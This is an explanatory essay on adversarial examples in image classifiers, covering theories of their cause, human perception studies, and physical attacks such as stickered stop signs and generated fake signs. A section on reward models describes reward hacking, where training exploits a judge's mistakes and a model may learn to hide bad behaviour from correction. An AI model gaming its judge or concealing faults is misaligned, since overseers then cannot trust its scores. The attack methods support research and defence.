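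Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, a paper first released in October 2025, got further by controlling how much room the network has. In their artificial task, each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence in total. They can therefore recalculate the correct answer after any perturbation. The network first compresses the input with a table of weights **W**, then scores each class *c* by how far the result points along a direction **w**_c. To turn class *j* into class *k*, an attacker needs to raise the gap between their scores, and a perturbation δ changes that gap by

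(**w**_k − **w**_j) · **W**δ

For a given length of δ, this is largest when δ points along **W**ᵀ(**w**_k − **w**_j), where **W**ᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. The best attack can therefore be calculated in advance from the overlaps between classes. The researchers ran ordinary gradient attacks and compared their directions with the predicted ones, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The match was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts at each budget produced no adversarial examples.

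The researchers could also control how often attacks transferred between networks. When the inputs varied independently, networks with different random starts arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. That rose to 98% when the inputs rose and fell together in a strong pattern and the networks all learned nearly the same arrangement.

Stevinson and colleagues then put a similar bottleneck just before the last step of vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier. They tested whether the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects, such as raising an image's score for "ship" while changing its label from "truck" to "car". On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional bottleneck, but clean accuracy fell to 58.7%. With ten dimensions, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation was only 0.16. Attacks still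 succeeded, so overlaps in the last layer can't have been the main reason for them. Interference in earlier layers might have been, but the experiment did not measure it. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but may not be necessary.

### Which explanations can be true together

Non-robust features and superposition are compatible explanations, because the first concerns what there is to learn from the photographs and the second concerns how the network stores it. Gorton and Lewis interpret the perturbations in the mislabelling experiment as mixtures of useful features that interfere with each other, which would let a new network learn something useful from them. If they're right, the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. It is still evidence against random bugs as the only cause, though Nakkiran's attack shows that bugs do exist.

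Researchers disagree about what makes a pattern fragile. For Ilyas and colleagues, a faint texture is fragile because a small change to the image can reverse it. For Stevinson and colleagues, the same pattern could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features it overlaps with. Researchers could test these views by training a full-sized classifier on the same photographs with much less superposition, then measuring its robust accuracy. A large rise would favour superposition, and no change would favour fragile patterns in the photographs. Gorton and Lewis say they can't yet do this experiment. The artificial task doesn't settle the question because its inputs contain no fragile patterns.

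No explanation had become the consensus by late 2026. The theory of non-robust features comes closest. Crawford and colleagues describe it as widely accepted, though their paper is about what it leaves out. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues still called the origins of adversarial examples mysterious. In August, *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) attributed adversarial examples to the geometry of the models and cited the linear argument from 2014. Stevinson and colleagues write that researchers now accept that several causes contribute. They add that an attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, so removing one cause may only expose the next.

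## Does the weakness show that we do not understand these classifiers?

Adversarial examples partly show that we do not understand these classifiers. They show that a classifier's rule for "panda" differs from the one people use. They are much weaker evidence that nobody can describe the classifier's rule or predict its mistakes, which is what people often mean by not understanding a classifier.

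The argument from adversarial examples to poor understanding has four steps:

1. Researchers took a high score on test images as evidence that a classifier had learned a category such as "panda".
2. For almost any image that a classifier labels correctly, an attacker can find another that looks the same to people but gets a different label.
3. If two images look the same to people, they belong in the same category, so the classifier's rule does not match the category.
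4. A classifier can therefore score highly without having learned the category, and its score is weaker evidence than it seemed that it is safe to use.

Goodfellow and colleagues drew this conclusion in 2014, writing that even classifiers with excellent scores are "not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label". They compared such a classifier to a Potemkin village because it works on naturally occurring images but fails on images that would hardly ever occur by chance. They found this especially disappointing because researchers had been using a network's internal activity to measure how alike two images look to people. That measure is flawed if two images with no visible difference can end up in different categories.

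The comparison to a Potemkin village, which has no houses behind its fronts, goes a little too far. A classifier correctly labels thousands of photographs that were not in its training set, and some of the fragile patterns it relies on do help identify real frogs, so it has learned a working rule, though a different one from ours.

Adversarial images may not always look the same to people as the originals. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) examines a classifier that combines several resolutions of the same image, and reports that some of the perturbations that fooled it also changed what people saw, in a similar way. These perturbations changed each pixel value by at most 8/255, which researchers usually assume never changes what a person sees. This is a problem for experiments that count every such case as the classifier's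 mistake, but not for the ostrich pictures, where the changes were far smaller.

Even if all four steps hold, the classifier still works on the photographs it will normally get. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, by Zack M. Davis, gives two reasons to worry anyway. First, many real programs have to handle inputs from untrusted people. Second, and in Davis's view more forward-looking, the errors show how little we understand what we are building, whether or not we expect an attacker. Designers may think they have trained a machine to recognise birds when it has learned "a squiggly alien set in imagespace" that includes many obvious non-birds and leaves out many obvious birds.

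### Three different claims

"We don't understand image classifiers" can mean that a classifier's rule differs from ours, that we can't describe its rule, or that we can't predict where it will fail. One of these can be true without the others. A spam filter that blocks every message containing the word "lottery" has a rule unlike anyone's idea of spam, but anyone can describe it and predict its mistakes. Most people can't describe how they recognise their friends' faces, yet they agree about who is who.

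Adversarial examples directly support the claim that the rules differ. A commenter on Davis's essay found this unsurprising, since a model that doesn't learn exactly as human vision does will make different mistakes. That is true, but the extent of the difference is still surprising. The classifier labels a near-copy of a clear photograph of a school bus "ostrich", whereas one might have expected disagreements only about blurred or borderline pictures.

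A classifier can have adversarial examples even when we can describe its rule completely. The linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s uses only one weight for each of 784 pixels and a constant. Goodfellow and colleagues could print the weights as a picture, yet the classifier was still easy to fool.

Anyone with a deep network's weights can work out its answer to any image, but the weights don't give people a usable description of what makes the network classify an image as a panda. Better evidence that we lack such a description, which doesn't depend on adversarial examples, comes from the less famous half of the paper by Szegedy and colleagues. Researchers had been trying to interpret networks one unit at a time, a unit being one of the numbers in a layer. They collected the images that activated a unit most strongly and looked for what those images had in common, such as a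 round stroke at the bottom of a digit. Szegedy and colleagues did the same with random mixtures of units and found that those images seemed to have just as much in common. The method would therefore have produced a plausible description of almost anything in the layer, so a plausible description was poor evidence that a single unit had a meaning of its own.

People can predict these failures much better with a classifier's weights than by only looking at the pictures. With the weights and a photograph, an attacker can calculate a perturbation from a single gradient and be fairly confident that it will work. Researchers disagree about how well people do from the pictures alone. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people could often anticipate the label a machine had given to a strange image, across collages, patterns like television static, handwritten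 digits, photographs and 3D objects. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) found that this agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and images. Some of it came from educated guesses based on colour and the short list of possible answers, and agreement fell almost to chance in experiments that controlled for such things.

Even the more favourable result concerns images that already look odd. People may be able to guess which label a machine gave to a patch of static without being able to notice that an ordinary-looking photograph will fool it. An engineer would also like to know the whole range of images a classifier can handle before using it. Attacks can't establish this range, because they find failures one at a time, and when one attack finds none, a better one may still succeed.

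### Would an explanation of the errors be enough?

If researchers settled the dispute about causes, the argument that the weakness shows we do not understand these classifiers might seem to fail, because an error that everyone can explain is no longer a sign of ignorance. According to Davis, if the theory of non-robust features is right, the program is fine and the mistake lies with people who expected a test on ordinary photographs to pick out the rule they had in mind.

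But even if we can explain why classifiers in general make these errors, we may not know which patterns a particular classifier relies on. We might know that it uses some faint textures without knowing which ones, or when they will outweigh the shape of an ear. A more useful explanation would let someone calculate from a network's internals which changes to an image will alter its answer. Stevinson and colleagues did this for small artificial networks in their work on superposition, but their predictions were poor for a more realistic classifier.

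So the objection is right that a good enough explanation would count as understanding, and would let engineers describe the classifier's rule and predict its failures. But it would not make that rule the same as ours. The classifier for 3s and 7s is as well understood as any program could be, and because we understand it, we know in advance that nobody should use it to read cheques from strangers.

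### Pictures that fool people

Another objection is that people may have adversarial examples too. People fooled by optical illusions still know what a line is, so perhaps a classifier that mislabels some images has still learned what a panda is. Several groups have tested whether images made to fool networks also affect people.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people images for 63 or 71 milliseconds each. A rapid series of random patterns followed each image, and the person pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". The researchers could not design perturbations from the brain's internal workings, so they relied on transfer from artificial networks. They looked for perturbations that fooled ten networks at once, and put a layer in front of each network that blurred the image towards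 its edges, roughly as the eye does. The perturbation budget was 32/255, four times the usual one, and the changes were visible.

Any visible noise might cause mistakes, so Elsayed and colleagues also tested people on images with the same perturbation turned upside down. The noise kept its amount and texture but no longer lined up with the picture, and it changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. Most people did worse with the perturbation the right way up (22 of 35 with cats and dogs, 16 of 24 with spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 with broccoli and cabbage). *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) puts the average increase in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points.

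In a further test, neither of the two available answers was correct. People might be shown an airplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". In all three groups, they chose the category the image had been perturbed towards more than half the time, which blurring or noise alone would not explain. But the effect largely depended on the image being shown only briefly. With no time limit, people generally named the original object correctly.

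Veerabadran and colleagues then tried much smaller perturbations and let people look for as long as they liked. They showed two altered copies of the same picture side by side, such as an omelette perturbed towards "cat" in one and "truck" in the other, and asked which looked more like a cat. With changes of at most 2 steps out of 255, people chose the copy perturbed towards the class they were asked about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. The bias in people was small but reliable across hundreds of participants, and it grew as larger perturbations were allowed.

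In *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, a talk about these experiments, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) described the bias at this budget as 2 to 3%. He took it as a reason to worry that AI might one day manipulate people with content aimed at their particular brains. The experiments fall short of showing this. The perturbations slightly shifted people's guesses when they had to choose between two wrong answers. But when Veerabadran and colleagues asked what was in a single picture, people made few mistakes even at 16/255, so the perturbations had not changed what they took the picture to show.

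The effect was much larger when researchers used different networks to make the perturbations. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used classifiers that had been through adversarial training. Their 119 participants saw altered images for 200 milliseconds each and chose among nine categories, such as dog, frog and crab. They limited the straight-line distance between the original and the altered image to 30. Two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart, and random changes of length 30 don't affect people's answers.

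Perturbations from an ordinary classifier had almost no effect on people, but when the perturbations came from a robust classifier, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. Varying the display time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

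These changes are much bigger than those in the ostrich pictures that started the subject. A distance of 30 across 150,528 pixel values is a typical change of about 20 steps out of 255, more than ten times the change in those pictures. Many of the altered images also show visible traces of the new animal. If most people now see a frog, a classifier that answers "frog" agrees with them, and it is doubtful that anyone has been fooled. Elsayed and colleagues had raised this difficulty earlier. An altered image is no longer a photograph of any real scene, so researchers need some way to decide what it "really" shows. They normally ask people who have plenty of time, but that method can't reveal a picture that fools everyone.

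People may well have other weaknesses that nobody has found, since no one can compute a gradient through a brain. If so, a few bizarre errors don't show that a system has no grasp of a category. But the argument about understanding depends only on the weaker claim that the classifier's rule differs from ours. These experiments support that claim, because the perturbations that completely change an ordinary network's answer barely affect people.

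### Robust classifiers and human categories

Davis took the result from Gaziv and colleagues as a hopeful sign. If attacks on a robust classifier also work on people, the classifier must be responding to much the same things as people, and adversarial training may be bringing its rule closer to ours. Perturbations had to be about twice as strong to have the same effect on people as on the classifiers, so the match was incomplete, though far better than for ordinary classifiers.

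In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this with pictures designed to make robust classifiers disagree. They took two classifiers and two categories, such as "lion" and "race car", and searched an image generator's output for a picture that one classifier confidently labelled "lion" and the other "race car". They did this for every pairing of four robust classifiers and eight categories, and kept 1,008 pictures. Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit, and ten people judged each picture.

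Each classifier matched people's answers on the pictures designed for it between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, or about chance. The majority view of the other people who saw the same picture matched between 85.0% and 86.8% of the time. The classifiers' low scores follow partly from the design. The two classifiers always gave opposite answers, so whenever one agreed with a person the other did not, and the four scores had to average about 50%. No classifier did clearly better than the rest, which is more informative, because one that had learned the human categories would have matched people's answers in nearly all its disagreements with other classifiers.

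A second comparison avoids this problem. Reznik and colleagues gave the pictures to 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make them. On average, these classifiers agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The classifiers that were hardest to fool did not agree with people more often.

None of this contradicts the earlier results. Adversarial training teaches a classifier to give the same answer within a small distance of each training photograph, but doesn't directly constrain its answers further away. The pictures were extreme cases found by searching for disagreement, so they don't show how often robust classifiers and people disagree about ordinary photographs. But they do show that eliminating a classifier's adversarial examples would not be enough to make it categorize images as people do.

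### From classifiers to learned judges

Safety researchers care about this partly because they use networks to judge other networks. A reward model is a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, so that it can score new answers roughly as people would. Companies then train a language model to produce answers that score highly. They use the score in place of human approval, which is too slow and expensive to collect for every answer.

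Training a language model against a reward model resembles an attack on a classifier. An attacker holds the classifier fixed and searches for pixel changes that raise the score of a wrong label, much as training holds the reward model fixed and searches for behaviour that raises its score. The score can rise because the answer improved or because the reward model made a mistake, and the search does not distinguish between the two. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that researchers check a reward model on one collection of answers, but training changes which answers the language model gives, so accuracy on the old collection does not guarantee accuracy on the new one.

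Training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. In that case there is a formula for where ideal training would end up, which *CriticHack* (2026), a study of networks that judge robots from camera images, uses to predict which mistakes will grow:

new share of an outcome ∝ old share × e^(score/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty, and ∝ means that the shares are then scaled to add up to 100%. In a hypothetical example, a robot has to put a cup on a shelf. At first it succeeds in 39% of attempts, and the judge scores these 0.8. In 60% it plainly fails and scores 0. In the remaining 1%, the cup ends up in front of the shelf but looks from the camera as if it were on the shelf, and the judge gives a perfect 1. The judge seems excellent, since it tells success from failure in 99% of attempts.

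| | Real successes | Failures that look like successes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39% | 1% | 0.32 |
| Strong penalty (β = 0.1) | 84% | 16% | 0.83 |
| Weaker penalty (β = 0.05) | 42% | 58% | 0.92 |

Moderate training more than doubles the robot's success rate. Further training then halves that rate while the judge's score keeps rising, because a mistake that was rare at first scores slightly higher than real successes and increasingly displaces them.

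The same pattern occurs in practice. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimizing too hard against an imperfect reward model eventually lowered performance on a better measure. This happened even without training, when they simply picked the highest-scoring of many answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a recent case in which a model was trained on medical questions and scored using rubrics, or lists of criteria. A stricter measure of quality peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and had fallen by step 600. The training score kept climbing after the peak and reached 72%.

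Some of the mistakes that such searches exploit are mundane. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a wrong answer to a mathematics question that scored higher than 99.8% of all the answers. It was long and full of careful-looking steps. As in the panda example, the network does well on ordinary inputs but badly on inputs that someone, or some training process, has selected for their effect on it. However, these are not adversarial examples in the original sense, because nobody made an invisible change to a good answer.

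*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that most plans for keeping a powerful AI system safe use helper systems to train or check it. If the helpers have weaknesses, the main system may learn to exploit them, and the plan would then fail. The essay rates this risk as high when the main system learns from the helper's score. It rates the risk lower when the main system only imitates human examples, or when people use the helper for a final inspection, because training then does less to encourage the main system to fool the helper. Ordinary gradient methods are enough to find many of these weaknesses.

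FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance of solving the problem before AI transforms society, a 45% chance of solving it only afterwards, and a 35% chance of never solving it. It acknowledged that these were subjective guesses and that more capable systems might turn out to be robust without special effort. One piece of evidence against that possibility was that researchers had trained an opponent that beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human player, in 97% of games.

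A commenter on the essay objected that a reward model only has to be right about the answers the language model currently gives, not robust to everything. If the language model starts to exploit a mistake, reviewers will see the bad answers and their ratings will correct the reward model, so training can continue. On this view, a fragile reward model needs more human feedback but doesn't make the method fail. The commenter also expected failures of this kind to be harmless, since they would make the product worse and the company would want to fix them. The penalty for moving away from the original behaviour also helps, as the robot example shows.

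A defender of the essay replied that the extra feedback might be impractical if people had to correct most mistakes one by one. The defender was also less sure that the failures would be harmless. Once training has rewarded some bad behaviour, later corrections might remove it or might teach the system to hide it better. One suggested precaution was to return the language model to an earlier version whenever people correct the reward model, so that it doesn't keep what it learned from the reward model's mistake.

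The newer evidence supports part of each position. It confirms that training finds and amplifies a judge's mistakes, but a careful reader would not be fooled by the apologies or the wordy wrong answer. The commenter's argument explicitly assumes that the AI can't easily fool people. That assumption is reasonable for a short answer to a mathematics question, but much less safe for thousands of lines of code or a long plan, where people may want a learned judge precisely because they can't check the work themselves.

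Some judgements may also be harder to learn than others. In the comments on *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, one reader doubted that any judge could robustly predict whether a business plan will make money, because a tiny change to a plan can sometimes decide whether the business succeeds. Another replied that there is still a fact about which plans would be profitable. On this view, the worry is that a network could be accurate about every normal plan and still give a high score to an artificial one built to exploit it.

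## Do the attacks work on real objects seen through a camera?

The attacks can work on real objects seen through a camera, but usually only if the changes are large enough for people to see. Most of the attacks described so far changed the numbers in an image file and passed the file straight to a network. Someone who wants to fool a car or a surveillance camera usually has to alter an object or a scene instead, in a way that still works when a camera photographs it. Researchers call this a physical attack.

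### What gets lost on the way to the camera

The thousands of tiny changes in a perturbation only add up if each one lands on the right pixel. Suppose an attacker changes four neighbouring pixel values by +8, −8, +8 and −8. If the camera moves back until all four fall on a single pixel of its sensor, that pixel records their average, and the changes cancel out. If the camera moves sideways by one pixel, every change lands where the attacker needed the opposite one. Real perturbations are less regular, so a shift makes them about as weak as random noise.

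Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) describe further obstacles in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. Printers can't reproduce every colour, and they get others slightly wrong. A camera's sensor may not register a very small change. Light and weather vary, and the lens or the object may be dirty. An attacker who alters a road sign also can't control the background, which changes as the camera moves.

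### Photographs of printouts

Kurakin and colleagues measured this loss in 2016. They altered ImageNet photographs to fool a classifier called Inception v3, printed them on an office printer, and photographed the pages with a phone. They took the photographs in normal indoor light, with the phone pointed roughly straight at the page and the distance only loosely controlled. They then used software to crop each picture out of the photograph and ran the same classifier on it.

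They compared three attacks. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, and the second attack repeats smaller steps of the same kind. The third also takes repeated steps, but aims for the label to which the classifier originally gave the lowest probability. The table shows how often the classifier was right when the attacks could change each pixel by at most 16/255 of its range. The last column varies because each row uses a different random selection of 102 images.

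| Attack | Altered file | Photo of altered printout | Photo of unaltered printout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Repeated steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

The crudest attack lost none of its effect when the images were printed and photographed, while the attack that worked best on digital files lost most of its effect. Kurakin and colleagues think that repeated steps produce finer perturbations that depend on exact pixel values. The third attack did even worse on images chosen because the classifier had already mislabeled the digital versions with high confidence. Photographing the printouts restored the correct label for 87.5% of those images, compared with 72.2% of randomly chosen ones.

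The researchers also applied some of the camera's effects separately on a computer. Changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the successes of the first two attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80 or 90% of the successes of the repeated-step attacks. So for flat printouts, losing fine detail hinders the attacker much more than a change in the light.

### The argument from distance

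Lu, Sibai and colleagues centred their case in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017) on the fact that a car's camera films a stop sign from many distances and angles as the car approaches. If a perturbation works from only a few of them, the car will still recognise the stop sign in most frames, and a simple majority vote over the frames will correct the rest.

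Lu and colleagues tested this on YOLO, a detector, which draws a box around each object it finds in a scene and labels it, whereas a classifier gives one label to the whole image. They altered 100 closely cropped photographs of stop signs, printed them on ordinary paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. With the repeated-step attack, YOLO detected the altered signs 45% as often as the unaltered ones from the nearer position, and 96% as often from the farther one. They also attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it. YOLO once mistook an altered sign for a sports ball, in two frames, but otherwise responded to altered and unaltered prints in much the same way.

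The 96% figure is less impressive than it looks, and the driving test is better evidence. From 0.5 metres, the detector found 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of the altered ones. From 1.5 metres, it found 28% and 27%. It missed most of the altered signs at both distances, and the ratio rose because it also missed more of the unaltered ones from farther away.

Neither test could show that physical attacks were impossible, because Lu and colleagues had calculated each perturbation for a single view. They acknowledged this by asking whether anyone could make an adversarial example that worked under most viewing conditions. They thought that if nobody could, such examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

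### Averaging over many views

Athalye (2017) replied the following week in *Robust adversarial inputs*. He agreed that ordinary perturbations are fragile. A picture of a cat, altered so that a classifier labelled it "desktop computer", went back to "tabby cat" when he enlarged it by a factor of 1.002, which moves the edges of a 300-pixel-wide image by about a third of a pixel. But he also made altered pictures that kept their wrong label when he resized, rotated and shifted them. He did this by including those changes when he calculated the perturbations.

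Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) set out the method in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. They call it expectation over transformation, "expectation" being the mathematical term for an average. Instead of looking for the perturbation that works best on one image, the attacker looks for the one that works best on average over many simulated views:

maximise over *x*′: average over *t* of [ log P(*y* | *t*(*x*′)) − λ · *d*(*t*(*x*′), *t*(*x*)) ]

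Here *x* is the original picture, or the colouring of a solid object, and *x*′ is the altered version. Each *t* is a random transformation, which might rotate, resize or darken the picture, or add camera noise. For a solid object, *t* draws the object as seen from a random angle. P(*y* | *t*(*x*′)) is the probability that the classifier gives to the attacker's chosen label *y* after that transformation. The term *d* measures how different the two versions look, and λ sets how much the attacker cares about keeping that difference small.

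The logarithm heavily penalises a perturbation that fails from some viewpoints. For example, across ten views, one perturbation might give the wrong label a probability of 99% in one view and 1% in the other nine, so its average logarithm is about −4.1. Another might give the wrong label a probability of 80% in all ten views, for an average of about −0.2. The second scores much higher under this method, although the first works better in its one good view.

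In simulation, Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs and tested each one in 1,000 random views. On average, the classifier gave the wrong label they had chosen in 96.4% of the views. They then 3D-printed a turtle in colour, with a surface pattern calculated to make the classifier label it a rifle, and photographed it 100 times from different positions. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82% of the photographs, gave another wrong label in 16% and correctly labelled it a turtle in 2%. A baseball altered to look like an espresso to the classifier was labelled an espresso in 59% of photographs and a baseball in 10%. The classifier correctly labelled unaltered prints of both objects.

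The turtle is better evidence that attacks can survive changes in angle than changes in distance. The farthest camera position in the simulated views was only a fifth farther away than the nearest, whereas a car's camera may first capture a sign from dozens of metres away. The attack may fail from views outside the chosen range, and widening that range generally requires a larger perturbation. Some of the altered objects had visible markings, though people could still recognise the objects.

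### Stickers on stop signs

Eykholt and colleagues applied a similar idea to road signs in the same month. They averaged over both real photographs of a stop sign from different positions and simulated changes, confined the perturbation to the sign itself, and penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce. In their best-known result, they put a few black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a classifier they had trained on 17 kinds of American sign labelled it "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 test positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet and angles of up to 60 degrees.

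They also filmed the sign from a car approaching at up to 20 miles an hour. The classifier gave the same wrong label in 84.8% of the frames they sampled. At that rate, a majority vote across the frames would still give the wrong label.

In October, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) replied with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran two common detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the pictures and videos from the sticker experiments. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones.

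Lu and colleagues attributed this to how Eykholt and colleagues had cropped each frame to the sign before giving it to the classifier. Close cropping and resizing make near and distant signs fill the picture equally, which removes much of the variation the attack was supposed to survive. A detector has to find the sign itself, and it places its boxes imprecisely, so the pattern keeps shifting within the box. Lu and colleagues also pointed out that nobody needs a program that only labels closely cropped road signs. When Eykholt and colleagues later cropped the pictures at random, keeping most of the sign in view, the same classifier gave the wrong label they had chosen about 70% of the time.

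By December, Lu's group had partly changed its mind. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) calculated patterns from videos of a camera approaching stop signs, printed them and stuck them to a real sign. Two of the three designs made little difference. The third altered the sign drastically, and Faster R-CNN detected it in 37% of frames, compared with 74% for an ordinary sign nearby. Patterns confined to a small part of the sign mostly failed, which seemed to rule out attacks with small stickers.

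In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) then successfully used stickers in a hiding attack, which makes a detector miss an object that is there. They extended the averaging to signs of different sizes in different parts of the scene, and calculated the patterns using only YOLO. The table shows the share of video frames in which each detector missed the stop sign.

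| Alteration and detector | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the sign, YOLO | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| Stickers on the sign, YOLO | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Poster covering the sign, Faster R-CNN | 85.9% | 40.2% |

So the answer to Lu and colleagues' question was yes, at least within about 30 feet. The drop to 40.2% shows how much less effective an attack could be outdoors when the attacker didn't know which detector they faced. These detectors are now obsolete, and the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The lasting results are that averaging over views can keep an attack working as the camera moves, and that fooling a classifier doesn't guarantee fooling a detector.

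### Imperceptible or merely inconspicuous

None of these stickers and posters was imperceptible. Eykholt and colleagues called their perturbations "visible, but inconspicuous", meaning that people would notice them but think nothing of them. They designed the perturbations to look like graffiti, which people expect on road signs and ignore.

An adversarial patch goes further by completely replacing the part of the image it covers. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) designed a brightly patterned sticker to work on average across random photographs, positions, sizes and rotations, so it was not tied to a particular scene. A classifier was 97% confident that a photograph of a table with a banana on it showed a banana. When the researchers put the sticker on the table, the classifier labeled the new photograph a toaster with 99% confidence. A picture of a real toaster of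 the same size was much less effective.

Brown and colleagues suggest that the patch works because a classifier has to give one label to a photograph that may show several things, so it learns to report whatever stands out most. The patch stands out more than any real object. This makes the mistake a little less mysterious than the mistakes on the ostrich pictures, although a person who ignored the banana would still not call the sticker a toaster. The patch was less powerful against a phone app that the researchers had not used to design it, where it had some effect only when it filled a large part of the picture.

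Physical attacks are usually visible, though *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) still introduces the danger to cars by saying that people can't see the perturbations. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) found exceptions when it repeated the experiment by Kurakin and colleagues with perturbation budgets of 2/255 to 16/255. Printing destroyed ordinary perturbations, but with those calculated to allow for distortion from printing and photographing, the classifier often got every photographed picture wrong. These were flat printouts, though, and the stop-sign attacks needed much larger changes to survive a moving camera.

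A visible change is weaker evidence of a problem with what classifiers have learned than an invisible one, because people can see a difference that might explain the new label. But people can still read a stop sign with stickers on it, so a classifier that labels it a speed limit sign is clearly using a different rule from theirs.

An attacker doesn't need to hide an alteration, as long as the system fails before anyone removes it. Brown and colleagues note that many systems run without a person checking each input, and that someone who notices a patch may take it for art. Making visible changes also frees the attacker from the perturbation budget. A classifier that resists changes of up to 8/255 in every pixel may still fail when a sticker completely changes a few hundred pixels, so robust accuracy at that budget doesn't measure its safety on a road. Visibility still has a drawback for the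 attacker, because a police officer or road worker can see the sticker and take it down.

### Generated signs and disguised edges

Much recent work tries to make the alterations harder to notice. Earlier designs imitated rust, snow or shadows, or projected light onto the sign. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) observe that most stickers cover the numbers and arrows drivers look at, so drivers soon notice that something is wrong. They instead put the pattern around the sign's edge and train a network to match the pattern's colour and texture to the sign's. Their highest success rate was 90%, and they also tested printed versions from several distances and angles. But their targets were classifiers, and a real system first has to find the sign, as Lu and colleagues objected in 2017.

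*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an appearing attack, which makes a detector report an object that isn't there. The researchers used an image generator to make pictures that a detector identifies as a stop sign or a speed limit sign, but that people are supposed to see as a logo or street art. An attacker could put such a picture on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van without touching a real sign.

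They printed the pictures as posters 60 centimetres square and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away, at several angles and in different light. Overall, the detector they had used to design the posters reported the chosen sign in 83.3% of frames. The false 5 km/h speed limit sign worked in at least 96% of frames by day and by night. The false stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine but only 47.8% at night, when it worked worst from far away.

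The newer method's main advantage is that its attacks transfer, meaning they work on many different detectors. In a simulated comparison on eight detectors, an older attack that adjusts individual pixels succeeded 98.6% of the time on the detector used to design it, but no more than 20.4% of the time on any of the others. The newer method's generated stop signs succeeded 42% to 100% of the time, depending on the detector. Ma and colleagues say that nobody yet understands why the signs transfer so well.

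The researchers also ran a driving simulator, in which a virtual car stopped for the generated sign in all ten runs but never for the three older designs they tried. The detector recognised one of those only at close range, too late to affect the car's decision. Distance was the main objection in 2017, and this test measures its effect more directly than an average over frames does.

Ma and colleagues drove two production cars past their posters and also asked 121 people about the pictures. Only 21% thought a generated picture contained a real sign of the kind it imitated, compared with 90% for genuine signs. In a related test with 100 people, removing the word "STOP" from the design cut the share who recognised a stop sign to 19%, while a detector still reported one 82% of the time. People seem to rely mainly on the word, and the detector on shape and colour.

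The pictures were less successful as camouflage. Only 41% of people said such an image was likely to appear in daily life, though that is about three times the figure for the older pixel-based attacks.

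## Do altered road signs fool the cars people drive?

Altered road signs have fooled a few production cars, but most attacks that work on researchers' detectors fail on the cars people drive. Researchers tested 30 combinations of recent car model, sign and attack, and 28 failed to hide the sign. Attempts to make a car report a false sign or misread a speed limit have been more successful, perhaps partly because of how cars store the signs they have read.

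### From the camera to the brakes

A typical car camera takes about 20 pictures, or frames, a second. A detector searches each frame for signs. Lu's and Eykholt's groups were arguing about this step in 2017 and 2018. After detection, the car goes through several more steps before it brakes.

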